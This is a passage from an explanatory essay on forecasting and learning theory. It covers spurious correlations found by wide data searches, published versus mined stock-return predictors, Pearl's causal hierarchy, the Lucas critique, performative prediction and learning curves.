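Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model, meaning a set of candidate rules that the user considers worth trying. The algorithm then picks the candidate that fits best. Learning theory can justify this procedure relative to the model. Suppose that there are K candidate rules, and that the n training cases come independently from the same distribution as the cases to predict. Then, with at least 95% probability, the error rate of every candidate on the training data differs from its true error rate by no more than

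√( ln(40K) / 2n )

For 10,000 rules and 10,000 cases, this is 2.5 percentage points, so the rule with the fewest training errors is at most about five points worse than the best rule on the list. This holds whatever rules the list contains, which is why picking that rule makes more sense than picking the one with the most training errors.

The guarantee does not mean that the list contains a good rule. In a later paper, *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), Sterkenburg writes that no choice of model has an absolute justification, because for any set of candidates there are situations that none of them fits. The guarantee also no longer holds after a distribution shift, such as one caused by cleaner engines in the Los Angeles example.

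### How far a preference for simplicity goes

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023), Goldblum and colleagues accept the no-free-lunch theorems but argue that they matter little in practice because the problems people care about have a great deal of structure in common. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given piece of data. A very short program can output a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list itself.

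Simple sequences are extremely rare among all possible ones. There are 2ⁿ sequences of n binary digits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ programs more than 20 digits shorter, so fewer than one sequence in a million can be compressed by that much. Yet ordinary software routinely compresses text and measurements by far more. Real data therefore come from a tiny and unusually orderly part of the possibilities Wolpert averaged over. Goldblum's team concludes that a general preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data, and that neural networks have such a preference. Other researchers have tested for this preference in experiments on trained networks.

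This is a good reply to anyone who uses the theorems to argue that forecasters need a theory of their subject. It supports Sutton's position that very general assumptions can replace specialised knowledge. But a preference for simplicity is still an assumption, and what counts as simple depends partly on the programming language used to measure program length. In a language with a basic word for "grue" and none for "green", green would take longer to define. Changing the language alters all program lengths by at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for an enormous record but can change which of two explanations of a short record counts as simpler. There is also no general procedure for calculating Kolmogorov complexity, so working methods rely on substitutes such as a small number of variables or smooth curves, and each substitute has its own bias.

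### What a wide search finds in noise

The guarantee for a list of K rules weakens as K grows. A similar calculation shows how good a useless predictor can look when it is chosen from many candidates.

Suppose that a forecaster has T past values of some series, such as monthly sales, and compares them with N candidate predictors that have nothing to do with it. Over a finite record, the correlation with a useless predictor is seldom exactly zero. It varies around zero in a roughly normal distribution with a standard deviation of about 1/√T. The chance of its being more than c standard deviations from zero shrinks roughly as e^(−c²/2), so about N × e^(−c²/2) of the predictors will get that far by luck. This number falls to one when c = √(2 ln N). The largest correlation in the search is therefore about

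r_max ≈ √(2 ln N / T)

With 10,000 predictors and 100 periods, the formula gives √(18.4/100), or 0.43, which is slightly higher than the 0.39 or so from a more exact calculation. If a forecaster had tested only one predictor, a correlation that strong would arise by luck less than once in 10,000 times. Someone who sees the best predictor without hearing about the other 9,999 will naturally take it seriously, but its correlation will vary around zero again in the next 100 periods.

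The formula also shows that "more data" can mean more periods or more predictors, which have opposite effects on the largest accidental correlation. Four times as many periods would halve it, from 0.43 to 0.21. Increasing the number of predictors from 10,000 to 100 million would instead raise it from 0.43 to 0.61.

David Leinweber, a specialist in quantitative investing, searched a United Nations CD of economic data on 140 countries for series that matched the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, according to CBS News. According to the financial columnist Zweig (2009), butter production in Bangladesh "explained" 75% of the variation in the index's annual returns over 13 years. Leinweber wrote in *Stupid Data Miner Tricks* that he meant this as a blatantly bogus use of data mining, to warn investors of the danger.

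Finding such a match takes little searching. Over 13 years, about one in 7,700 unrelated series would explain 75% of the variation by luck, so a disc with 55 series per country would contain about one on average. A first-person account quoted in *Which of all these series had the strongest correlation with U.S. stocks* gives the period as ten years, which raises the odds to about one in 840, and six series per country would be enough. Both estimates assume that the yearly values are independent. Two series that both rise over time match even more easily.

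Leinweber then raised the figure to 95% by adding cheese production, and to 99% by adding the sheep population. Adding variables to a regression always improves its fit to past data. With T observations, k useless predictors chosen without searching for a good fit explain on average k/(T − 1) of the variation, so nine of them will fit ten years of returns perfectly. The resulting predictions for other years are described in the quoted account as "less than worthless".

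### Patterns that size alone guarantees

Accidental patterns are very likely in a large database, and some are unavoidable. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) uses this fact to argue against the idea that data needs no interpretation once there is enough of it. Its proofs draw partly on Ramsey theory, which studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order has to appear in it.

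Van der Waerden's theorem, a classic result of this type, applies to the dry and rainy days above. Any record of nine days contains three equally spaced days with the same weather. Eight days are not enough, since the sequence DDRRDDRR contains no such three days. A record of 35 days must contain four such days, a record of 178 days five, and a record of 1,132 days six. This holds even if the record was generated by tossing a coin. Calude and Longo prove more generally that any sufficiently large database must contain arbitrary correlations because of its size, whatever the data are about. Since such correlations also appear in random data, they conclude that most correlations are spurious. In their view, searching large databases can enrich the scientific method but cannot replace it.

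The theorems correctly show that a pattern is not meaningful merely because it exists in a large database, but they do not show that forecasts from patterns fail. The regularities they guarantee are small compared with the data, such as six matching days in more than three years of weather, whereas a forecasting rule has to work on most of the days to which it applies. More importantly, the theorems concern patterns somewhere in the existing record, but a forecaster can test a particular pattern on new cases. A rule with no connection to what it predicts has a one in 2²⁰ chance, or about one in a million, of correctly calling 20 new coin tosses. So most of the correlations that pass such a test may be real, even if most correlations are spurious.

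The test becomes less reliable as the forecaster tries more rules on the same withheld data. Someone who tries a million useless rules on the same 20 tosses can expect about one to predict them all correctly. Withheld data protect against rules that fit by chance only if the search ends before anyone looks at those data, or if the forecaster allows for the number of rules tested.

### Mining company accounts for share returns

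Wide searches for patterns seem hard to defend in finance, because the data are noisy and investors try to exploit any pattern they find. Many finance researchers have believed that economic theory protects against accidental patterns. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022, revised December 2025) tested this belief directly in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*

The researchers started with 241 items from companies' annual accounts, such as inventories and long-term debt, and added the market value of each company's shares. They divided each item, and each item's change over the year, by one of 65 items that are usually positive. After removing duplicates, they had 29,315 ratios. They ranked companies by each ratio every June. For each ranking, they simulated buying the tenth of shares at one end and selling short the tenth at the other, a strategy that earns money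 if the first group does better than the second. A strategy's t-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. A useless strategy has a t-statistic above 2 or below -2 about 5% of the time.

The team compared these ratios with 173 predictors from papers published between 1973 and 2016. For each published predictor, they searched the ratios over the same years as the original paper and kept every strategy with a t-statistic above 2 or below -2, reversing those that had lost money. They scaled all the strategies to a return of 1% a month in the original period, then looked at the years that followed.

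The published predictors kept 53% of their original return and the mined ones 51%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. In the December 2025 version, the published predictors keep 56% and the mined ones 50% or 51%, with overlapping margins of error, according to the quantitative trader Samir Varma in *The Emperor Has No Alpha*. When returns are adjusted for several known influences, the mined predictors do better than the published ones.

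The search formula helps explain why this worked when butter did not. If all 29,315 ratios had been useless, about 1,300 would have passed the screen by luck in a typical period, but about 6,000 passed. The ratios overlap, so the number of lucky passes could vary widely, but the excess suggests that many of the patterns were real, and the later returns confirm it. Searching only the years 1963 to 1980 would have found several themes that academics became known for decades later, such as the poor returns of companies that expand their assets quickly or issue many new shares. The 20 strongest items from that search lost none of their power on average between 1981 and 2004, but after 2004 they earned only 40% of their original return. Overfitting would have shown up immediately, so the delay points to a change in the market. Returns are too noisy for Chen and colleagues to tell whether investors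 had learned from the published research or faster technology had removed the opportunities.

### Whether the type of theory matters

Chen and colleagues classified 173 predictors by how the papers explained them. They attributed 34 to risk, meaning that investors earn more on certain shares as compensation for greater danger, and 105 to mispricing, meaning mistakes by investors. For the other 34, the papers contained no clear position. Predictors based on risk ought to last best, because investors who learn of a mistake can correct it, whereas a danger remains after everyone knows about it. Yet these predictors lost 66% of their return after the original period, against 43% for the others. The difference is only marginally significant, but the data clearly rule out the idea that a risk-based explanation prevents decay.

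Mathematical models did not help either. Only 24 of the predictors had one, and the more rigorous the model, the worse the later returns. One researcher had built a detailed model of the whole economy, calibrated to match many features of the US economy, to explain why companies that own a lot of real estate earn higher returns. The corresponding strategy earned 0.08% a month from 2005 to 2023. However, only six predictors had models of this most rigorous type, too few to show that rigour does harm.

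Predictors without a stated explanation kept 9 to 31 percentage points more of their return than mined ones, depending on the measure. Varma concludes that "the less theory you have, the better you do", but that goes too far. The December 2025 paper calls the advantage modest, in a conclusion that the blogger himaginary (2026) quotes in a post with the paper's title. An earlier version of the paper suggests another reason for the advantage. Many of these predictors use past share prices, which the accounting ratios leave out, and several price-based predictors have done well. The most famous, momentum (buying shares that have recently risen), earned 0.72% a month after its original period, against 0.52% for comparable mined strategies. For the ratio of a company's book value to its market value, the mined strategies were slightly ahead, at 0.65% against 0.61%.

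The study is strong evidence that a published explanation adds little to the statistical evidence for a pattern, but weaker evidence against theory in general. Most of the papers used theory to explain a correlation they had also found in data, and the study suggests that academic discovery may itself be a form of data mining. Calculating tomorrow's weather from the equations of air flow is a different use of theory. The study also tests one predictor at a time, so it does not show whether theory helps in combining many.

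### What the choice of ratios assumes

Chen and colleagues also ran a search with almost no economic content, as the finance professor Campbell Harvey had suggested. They grouped companies by the first, second or third letter of their ticker symbols, the short codes that identify shares on an exchange. This made 80 groups and 3,160 strategies of buying one group and selling another. They again kept the strategies with a t-statistic beyond 2. These earned roughly nothing in later years, although the search was only about a tenth the size of the one through accounts.

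In slides for a 2024 conference, Chen and colleagues concluded that the type of data matters and the amount of mining does not. The search formula partly supports this. The highest t-statistic among N useless strategies is about √(2 ln N), which is 4.0 for 3,160 strategies and 4.5 for 29,315, so testing nine times as many strategies raises the highest t-statistic expected from luck by only about an eighth. The share of candidates that contain real information matters more. But that share usually falls as a search widens, because people tend to try the most plausible candidates first. Adding millions of ticker-letter strategies to the accounting ratios would have made the good ones hard to find.

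Choosing company accounts was therefore an important assumption, even though the search used no theory of share prices. Accountants designed these items to describe how a business is doing, and investors have used them to judge shares since at least the 1930s. Dividing one item by another makes large and small companies comparable, but assumes that proportions matter more than absolute amounts. Ranking companies against each other every June assumes that a ratio means much the same in different industries and decades. The team also waited six months after the end of each financial year before using its figures, because investors do not see the accounts as soon as the year ends.

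## Forecasting when causes or policies change

The accounting patterns that predicted share returns lost much of their predictive power after 2004, apparently because the market had changed. A forecaster has to know why a pattern held to judge whether it will survive a particular change, and that usually requires knowing the causes behind it.

### A barometer and a storm

Air pressure usually falls before a storm, so people have long used barometers to forecast bad weather. At a hypothetical harbour, the barometer's needle pointed to "low" on 100 of the last 1,000 mornings. A storm followed on 80 of those days and on only 20 of the other 900. A harbour master who knows no meteorology can use this record to forecast well.

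Now suppose a clerk starts turning the needle to "low" every morning. Storms still arrive on about one day in ten, but every day the harbour master forecasts an 80% chance of one. A low-pressure system used to cause both the reading and the storm, but now the clerk sets the reading. Someone could also interfere unintentionally by carrying the barometer to a lookout 200 metres up the hill, which would lower the reading by about 24 millibars, as much as a deep depression might. If the barometer has always hung in the same room, the old records contain no information about either kind of interference.

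*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with two dice. If a player sees that the dice add up to two, both must show a one, so their difference is zero. If the player merely announces a total of two, whatever the dice show, the difference is still zero only one time in six.

### Two causal models with the same data

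With the barometer, everybody knows which way the causes run. Often nobody does, and two causal models can fit the same records perfectly while disagreeing about what an intervention would do. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a medical treatment. In the first model, one coin toss decides whether a patient gets the treatment and another decides whether the patient recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In the second model, there are four equally large groups of patients:

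| Group | Treated now? | Recovers now? | Recovers if everyone is treated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |

Both models produce the same records. A quarter of patients get the treatment and recover, a quarter get it and do not recover, and the untreated patients divide in the same way. But if a hospital treated everyone, half the patients would recover under the first model and three quarters under the second. The difference comes from group C, whose patients are the only ones who would benefit from the treatment but at present never get it. More records of the same kind could not show which model is right, but a trial that assigned the treatment at random would.

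Records can even make a harmful policy look beneficial. In another invented example from the same work, 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. Doctors give the drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, which in this population only people with natural resistance to the disease have. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. If every patient took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. An insurer could safely use the 74% figure to forecast the survival of treated patients as long as doctors kept prescribing the drug the same way, but a health minister who used it to justify treating everyone would cause many deaths.

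### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl divides questions about a system into three levels. The first is association, or what seeing one thing implies about another, such as the chance of a storm given a low reading. The second is intervention, or what would happen if somebody set a variable to a chosen value. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. In the drug example, about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived if they had taken the drug, but no experiment could establish this directly, because nobody can go back and treat those patients.

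According to Pearl's note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, randomised trials or a suitable causal model can answer questions at the second level, but questions at the third level require equations for how each outcome arises, or at least some properties of those equations.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the causal hierarchy theorem that, for almost every causal model, complete knowledge of one level leaves some questions at the next level open. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. Between the first two levels there are no exceptions. For every causal model, another matches it on all observations but differs on some intervention. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) includes the same result and describes it as a formal version of the rule that correlation never implies causation without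 assumptions.

Observational data can leave out much of the information needed to predict the effects of an intervention. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of systems with *n* variables in which a fixed-length description is enough to answer the observational questions, but the description needed for interventions grows in proportion to n². The gap remains even with infinitely many observations. This is a worst case, so real systems may have smaller gaps.

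The theorem is a strong objection to Chris Anderson's claim that correlation is enough, but it doesn't limit ordinary forecasting. For example, tomorrow's chance of rain is a first-level question if nobody interferes with the weather. Bareinboim and colleagues also warn that the theorem does not rule out causal inference. Much of their field consists of finding modest assumptions that let researchers use observations to answer questions about interventions. Researchers can also answer some of these questions with experimental data, without any theory of the mechanism.

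### Measurement without theory

Economists had a similar argument decades before Pearl. In 1946 Arthur Burns and Wesley Mitchell of the US National Bureau of Economic Research published *Measuring Business Cycles*, which set out methods for charting how economic series rise and fall between booms and slumps. In a 1947 review titled "Measurement Without Theory", Tjalling Koopmans objected that nobody can decide which series to measure without some idea of how the economy works. He also argued that statistical tests need a model of how chance enters the data. His most lasting objection was that economists cannot work out what a new policy would do unless they have modelled the decisions of consumers, firms and governments, because those decisions produce the regularities in the charts.

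The Bureau's method nonetheless had practical success. Mitchell and Burns had already identified series that tend to turn before the rest of the economy does, and forecasters still publish leading indicators derived from them. Like the harbour master's barometer, such indicators can be useful for forecasting without being causes, and a government could not end a recession by pushing one of them up.

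### The Lucas critique

By the 1970s economists had large models with equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. They used them to simulate policies as well as to forecast. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that the simulations were unreliable because people base their decisions on what they expect the government to do. If the policy changes, so do their expectations, and the equations estimated under the old policy no longer hold.

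The relation between inflation and unemployment provides a simple example. Suppose that unemployment is 5% when inflation is what people expected, and falls by half a point for each point of unexpected inflation:

unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

The central bank's rule is to aim for 2% inflation, which it misses by a random amount each year. People know the rule and expect 2%. Putting 2 into the equation gives

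unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation

An economist who plots unemployment against inflation will find this line. It fits the past perfectly and correctly predicts next year's unemployment from next year's inflation. It also seems to imply that accepting 6% inflation would reduce unemployment to 3%.

The central bank therefore changes its rule and aims for 6%. At first people still expect 2%, and unemployment does fall to 3%, which seems to confirm the line. Once they expect 6%, the relation becomes

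unemployment = 8 − 0.5 × inflation

and at 6% inflation unemployment is back at 5%. A longer record from the years of the old rule would not have helped, because it would only have measured the old line more precisely.

*The Lucas Critique Revisited* (2013), a post on the blog Uneasy Money, notes that Lucas acknowledged earlier versions of his critique and was motivated by Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps, who had argued in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would disappear if governments tried to exploit it. Lucas also accepted that the large models forecast well over short periods. Their users kept adjusting the constants in the equations to match recent data, which helps with next quarter's forecast but cannot show what a new policy would do.

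How much the critique matters in a particular case has to be settled by evidence. People may not change their behaviour if they don't notice a change of policy or don't believe it will last. Keynesian economists tested whether such changes in behaviour had caused the high inflation and unemployment of the 1970s, and generally concluded that they were not the main cause.

### Sims's reply

Lucas wanted economists to model what stays fixed when policy changes, such as people's preferences and the available technology. That required better theory, and in 1980 Christopher Sims questioned whether anybody had it. In "Macroeconomics and Reality" he argued that the causal claims of the large models depended on assumptions that nobody seriously believed. He used Lucas's own point about expectations against the theory economists relied on. To separate supply from demand, for example, a modeller has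 to find something that affects only one of them. Frost in Brazil damages the coffee harvest, but it may also affect demand, because Americans who read about the frost may stock up on coffee before the price rises.

Sims proposed to start from a model with far fewer assumptions, the vector autoregression. It predicts each variable from the recent past of all the variables:

y_t = v + A₁y_(t−1) + … + A_L y_(t−L) + ε_t

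Here y_t is the list of variables at time t, v is a list of constants, A₁ to A_L are tables of coefficients for the last L periods, and ε_t is the part of y_t that the past does not predict. Sims used six variables and four quarterly lags, which require 6 × 6 × 4 = 144 coefficients besides the constants. The data determine all of them, but someone has to choose the variables, the number of lags and the linear form.

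*From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) describes vector autoregressions as a standard tool of economic forecasting for four decades and explains why they do not by themselves identify causes. Even if past interest rates improve a forecast of inflation, raising rates might not change inflation in the same way. Central banks often raise rates when they expect inflation, so high rates can precede high inflation without causing it, as a low barometer reading precedes a storm. To estimate the effect of a policy change, an economist has to add assumptions, such as which variables can respond to one another within the same month.

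Lucas's own method is also open to the Lucas critique, according to a proof by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that Grossman discusses in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*. If people form sensible expectations about policy, they will have considered beforehand that the rule might change, so an economist cannot treat the change as a complete surprise. Predicting the effects of a policy requires causal assumptions, but the available ones may be false. A forecaster who has no credible theory and expects no change of policy may well do better with Sims's equations.

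### Forecasts that change what they predict

Sometimes the forecast itself causes the change. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Juan Perdomo and three colleagues analysed such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their framework, publishing or using a forecast changes the distribution of the data, and the forecaster can respond by retraining on the new data.

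Suppose that a navigation service forecasts the delay on a bridge, and that some drivers take another route when they see a long delay. With no forecast the delay is 30 minutes, and each minute in the forecast reduces it by half a minute:

actual delay = 30 − 0.5 × forecast

The service uses old records to forecast a delay of 30 minutes and publishes that figure. Drivers stay away, and the delay drops to 15 minutes. If the service then forecasts 15, the delay rises to 22.5 minutes, and forecasting 22.5 brings it down to 18.75. If the service keeps publishing the latest delay as its next forecast, the figures approach 20 minutes, a forecast that remains accurate after it is published.

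Retraining works here because the drivers react mildly. If each minute in the forecast reduced the delay by 1.2 minutes, a forecast of 15 minutes would lead to a delay of 12, and retraining on each new delay would then produce delays of 15.6, 11.3 and 16.5, with the swings continuing to grow. Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that, for well-behaved measures of error, repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the forecast. In their simulation of credit scoring, retraining converged when loan applicants adjusted their details slightly, but not when they adjusted them strongly.

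This result is encouraging for forecasting from data alone, because the navigation service can reach an accurate forecast without a model of drivers' decisions if it keeps learning from what happens. But the forecast it settles on may not be the best available, and a pessimistic forecast by the bank may keep borrowers in difficulty by helping to cause the outcome it predicts. Retraining also takes time that a government planning a single large reform does not have.

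### When good performance requires a causal model

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent able to perform well under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions to earn a payoff, which includes a forecaster rewarded for accuracy. The proof applies regardless of the agent's training or internal design.

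The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's decisions. The harbour example shows roughly how. An agent bets on "storm" or "no storm" and wins if it is right, while an experimenter controls the weather. The experimenter lowers the air pressure with probability *p* and otherwise forces the weather to stay fair. The agent knows this plan, including *p*, but gets no readings. If low pressure produces a storm 80% of the time, the chance of a storm is 0.8*p*, so a good agent switches its bet to "storm" when *p* passes 0.625. An observer can calculate the 80% from that switching point.

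Next, the experimenter sets the needle to "low" with probability *p* and otherwise forces a storm. The needle does not affect the weather, so storms keep their usual 10% frequency when the experimenter sets only the needle. The agent stops betting on "storm" when *p* passes 0.56. If the experimenter sets the needle to "high" instead, the agent switches at the same point, which shows that the needle has no effect. With enough such tests, an observer can reconstruct the causes and their strengths from the agent's bets.

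The result holds under demanding conditions. The agent must have low regret, meaning that its average payoff falls only slightly short of the best possible, after interventions on any variable in the environment and after random mixtures of interventions. As regret rises, the reconstructed model becomes less accurate and may miss weak causal links. The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, and the theorem leaves out a few finely balanced cases in which a cause has no effect on the average payoff. The agent's decisions must not affect the environment, so the result does not cover the navigation service or the central bank.

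Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can work without the last condition. A later paper, *General agents contain world models* (2025), studies agents whose actions do change their surroundings. It contains a related theorem, but also shows that an agent that maximizes only its immediate reward can act perfectly without learning how its surroundings develop.

Defenders of theory can take the theorem as support, because it implies that an agent cannot perform well under all these shifts without causal knowledge. But the theorem does not require a person to have written that knowledge down. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with small regret, and the agent may have learned that model from data. If so, general-purpose learning could supply the causal knowledge that its critics say it lacks. Richens and Everitt cite a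 neural network that researchers trained only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network formed an internal representation of the board, and when the researchers altered this representation, its predictions changed accordingly.

Whether a system can learn the causal model depends on which changes and interventions its training data include, not just on how much data there is. If the data contain only diseases and symptoms from a single population, then in general even an infinite number of cases cannot reveal which causes which, but data from populations where something has changed can in principle reveal it, even if nobody has recorded who has the disease. The theorem also bears on the claim that successful prediction makes understanding unnecessary, because researchers could extract a causal model from any forecasting system robust enough to meet the theorem's conditions,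 even if nobody had understood the system beforehand. Most useful forecasting systems face far fewer changes than the theorem requires, so their success does not prove that they contain a causal model.

### Shifts that defeat good economic models

Even models based on sound economic reasoning often forecast badly after a change. Michael Clements and David Hendry explained why in books and papers from the 1990s onwards. They found that the changes that damage forecasts most are usually shifts in the average level around which a series moves, rather than changes in how its parts interact.

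Many economic models assume that a series returns to a long-run level after a disturbance. Suppose that this level is 100 and that each period closes half of the remaining gap:

y_t = y_(t−1) + 0.5 × (100 − y_(t−1))

The model is correct until something outside it, such as a new law or a pandemic, lowers the long-run level to 80. Economists call such a lasting change a structural break. The series still closes half the gap in each period, but now moves towards 80. The table compares the model with a forecaster who always predicts the last value:

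| Period after the shift | Outcome | Model's forecast | No-change forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 85 | 95 | 90 |
| 3 | 82.5 | 92.5 | 85 |
| 4 | 81.25 | 91.25 | 82.5 |

The model's forecast is 10 too high in every period because it keeps forecasting a recovery to 100. The error of the no-change forecast falls from 10 to 5, 2.5 and 1.25. The no-change forecast requires no knowledge of the economy, but it uses the latest value, which already reflects part of the shift. Clements and Hendry concluded that when models are imperfect and such shifts occur, nobody can prove that causal variables will forecast better than noncausal ones. The Lucas example has the same form, since the policy change moved the equation's constant from 6 to 8 and left the slope unchanged.

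British money demand is one example. In the mid-1980s, British banks began to pay interest on current accounts, and people kept far more money in them. A respected model, which assumed that these accounts paid nothing, greatly underestimated how much people would hold. Forecasts based on recent changes recovered quickly. The model also worked again once economists added the new interest rate, with its other coefficients almost unchanged. Someone who understood the model could therefore repair it, and might have anticipated the shift when the banks changed their terms.

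These results are evidence against relying on a causal model after a break without revising it, but they don't show that simple methods foresee breaks. In the table, both forecasts miss the first period by the same amount. The no-change forecast then recovers quickly, but in calm times it usually does worse because it ignores the pull towards the long-run level. Forecasters often get some of both advantages by keeping a structural model and adjusting its constants after a run of errors in the same direction. In their review of the field, *Forecasting*, Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020) also recommend keeping simple methods in use because they are robust and less prone to overfitting than complex ones.

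### Causal predictors in new populations

Many machine-learning researchers have hoped that models that use only causes will transfer better to new places and populations. If smoking causes a disease, it should do so everywhere, whereas a sign of the disease may be reliable in one hospital and useless in another. Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this hope in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, using 16 prediction tasks involving health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. In the diabetes task, for example, they trained models on some racial groups and tested them on others.

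For each task, the researchers used published research to sort the variables. They labelled a variable causal only if it almost certainly influenced the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome influenced the variable. A wider "arguably causal" set added variables that plausibly influenced the outcome. For diabetes, they labelled 4 of the 25 variables causal, including education and former smoking, and 17 at least arguably causal. They then trained about 42,000 models, including boosted decision trees, neural networks and methods built to exploit causal structure.

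In all 16 tasks, the models that used every variable were the most accurate, within the margin of error, on both the original population and the new one. Models that used the wider causal set also did better than those that used the narrow one. The causal models lost at least as much accuracy as the others when they moved to a new population, and in seven tasks they mostly predicted the more common outcome. In five tasks the researchers could identify variables that the outcome itself affects, such as heart disease in people with diabetes. Adding these variables to the causes improved accuracy in the new population every time. The special causal methods, which the researchers could run on eight tasks, never beat standard models trained on the arguably causal variables.

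In the only exception, a task of predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, some models did better in new schools when they left out the variable for the skill tested, such as rounding. That variable is almost certainly a cause of whether pupils answer correctly, so the exception does not support relying on causal variables.

This is good evidence against the common practical advice that a forecaster who expects a different population should discard everything except the known causes, but much weaker evidence against the mathematics behind it. The theory assumes that the data include all the direct causes and that the outcome responds to them in the same way everywhere. Four variables cannot be all the causes of diabetes. Effects can also vary. Nastl and Hardt point out that smaller classes improved teaching results much more in Tennessee than in California. The theory also shows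 only that causal predictors give the best protection against the worst possible shift, so another model may do better when the shift is mild. In the researchers' own simulations, causal predictors did better only after a strong shift.

The 16 tasks compared existing populations and did not test what happens when someone deliberately changes a variable. In the diabetes data, health insurance is treated as a sign of the disease because people with diabetes have a strong reason to get cover. This sign may work equally well in every racial group. But if a government insured everyone, insurance would no longer help predict who has diabetes, and no comparison between the existing groups would have revealed this in advance.

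*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge helps a forecaster who also has a few cases from the new population. It gives two reasons why ordinary training often performs better in realistic tests. Forecasters can rarely tell from the available data which relationships will stay the same, and the relationships that do stay the same may predict too weakly to be useful.

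For linear models, the benefit of causal knowledge provably depends on how far apart the candidate predictors are in the new population. Large shifts usually separate them widely, so a few cases are enough to pick out the good one. When the candidates perform almost equally well, no algorithm can reliably identify the better one. If their average squared errors differ by 0.01, the forecaster needs on the order of 100 cases from the new population before the causal knowledge becomes useful.

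## When more data reduces error and when it does not

A forecaster who moves to a new population may learn more from 100 cases in that population than from a million cases in the old one. Even if the population never changes, additional cases reduce only one of the three parts of a forecast's error.

### Three parts of forecast error

Suppose a forecaster knows only the humidity at dawn, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every value is equally common, and the chance of rain equals the humidity, so at a humidity of 0.8 it rains on 80% of days. The best rule is to predict rain whenever the humidity is above 0.5. This rule is wrong on 20% of days with a humidity of 0.8, on about half of days with a humidity near 0.5, and on 25% of all days. That 25% is irreducible error, meaning that no better method or longer record can lower it as long as the predictors stay the same.

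A forecaster who doesn't know the rule might find the nearest analogue, the past day with the closest humidity, and predict the same weather again. An endless record would always contain a day with practically the same humidity. But two days with a humidity of 0.8 have different weather 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8), and over all humidities the forecast is wrong on a third of days. The method therefore adds 8.3 percentage points to the irreducible error. More cases do not remove this added error, because it comes from a model that is wrong or too simple. Slightly wrong weather equations and a straight line fitted to a curved relationship add error in the same way.

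With only *n* past days on record, even the nearest one may have a rather different humidity. Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, quote a formula for the resulting error rate:

1/3 + (3n + 5) / (2(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3))

The second term, the error from limited data, is 16.7 points with one day on record, 1.0 with ten and about 0.01 with 100. Adding more days soon makes almost no difference, but changing the method could still reduce the forecast error by up to 8.3 points. One such change is to take a majority vote among many past days with similar humidity.

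### The learning curve

A learning curve plots forecast error against the amount of training data. In many studies a power law with a floor fits it well:

E(n) = E∞ + a·n^(−b)

Here E∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited cases of the same kind. It contains both the irreducible error and the error from the model. The other term is the error from limited data, and *b* determines how quickly it shrinks. With E∞ = 0.20, a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the curve runs as follows:

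| Training cases | Error from limited data | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| 10,000 | 0.008 | 0.208 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0008 | 0.2008 |

The first 9,900 extra cases reduce the error by 7.2 points, and the next 990,000 reduce it by 0.72. If 5 of the 20 points of error that more data cannot remove came from an overly simple model, a better model would reduce the error by about seven times as much as those 990,000 cases.

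According to Hutter's *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), *b* is typically 1/2 or 1 for models with a fixed, finite number of parameters. Viering and Loog describe a more detailed result by Amari and Murata. If a model has *d* parameters and the forecaster chooses the values that make the observed data most probable, the expected error on new cases (on a logarithmic scale) is about H + d/2n, where H is the lowest possible error. The expected error on the training data is about H − d/2n, so it understates H by about as much as the error on new cases exceeds it. If the model is wrong, H is the error of the version of the model closest to the truth.

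Neural networks usually learn more slowly. Viering and Loog report exponents between 0.07 and 0.35 in a large study of translation, language, image and speech tasks. With an exponent of *b*, halving the error from limited data takes 2^(1/b) times as many cases, which is about seven times as many at 0.35 and 20,000 times as many at 0.07. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) links small exponents to problems with many dimensions. The method of analogues is an extreme case, because the distance to the best match shrinks with an exponent of only 1/D.

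A task can have a small exponent before it reaches its floor. The neural network study *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) found a floor in toy problems but had not yet reached one in any real application. This helps explain why Norvig and Sutton, who worked on language, speech and games, saw so much benefit from more data and computing power. Researchers have also measured learning curves for other subjects, including forecasts of people's lives from Dutch population registers.

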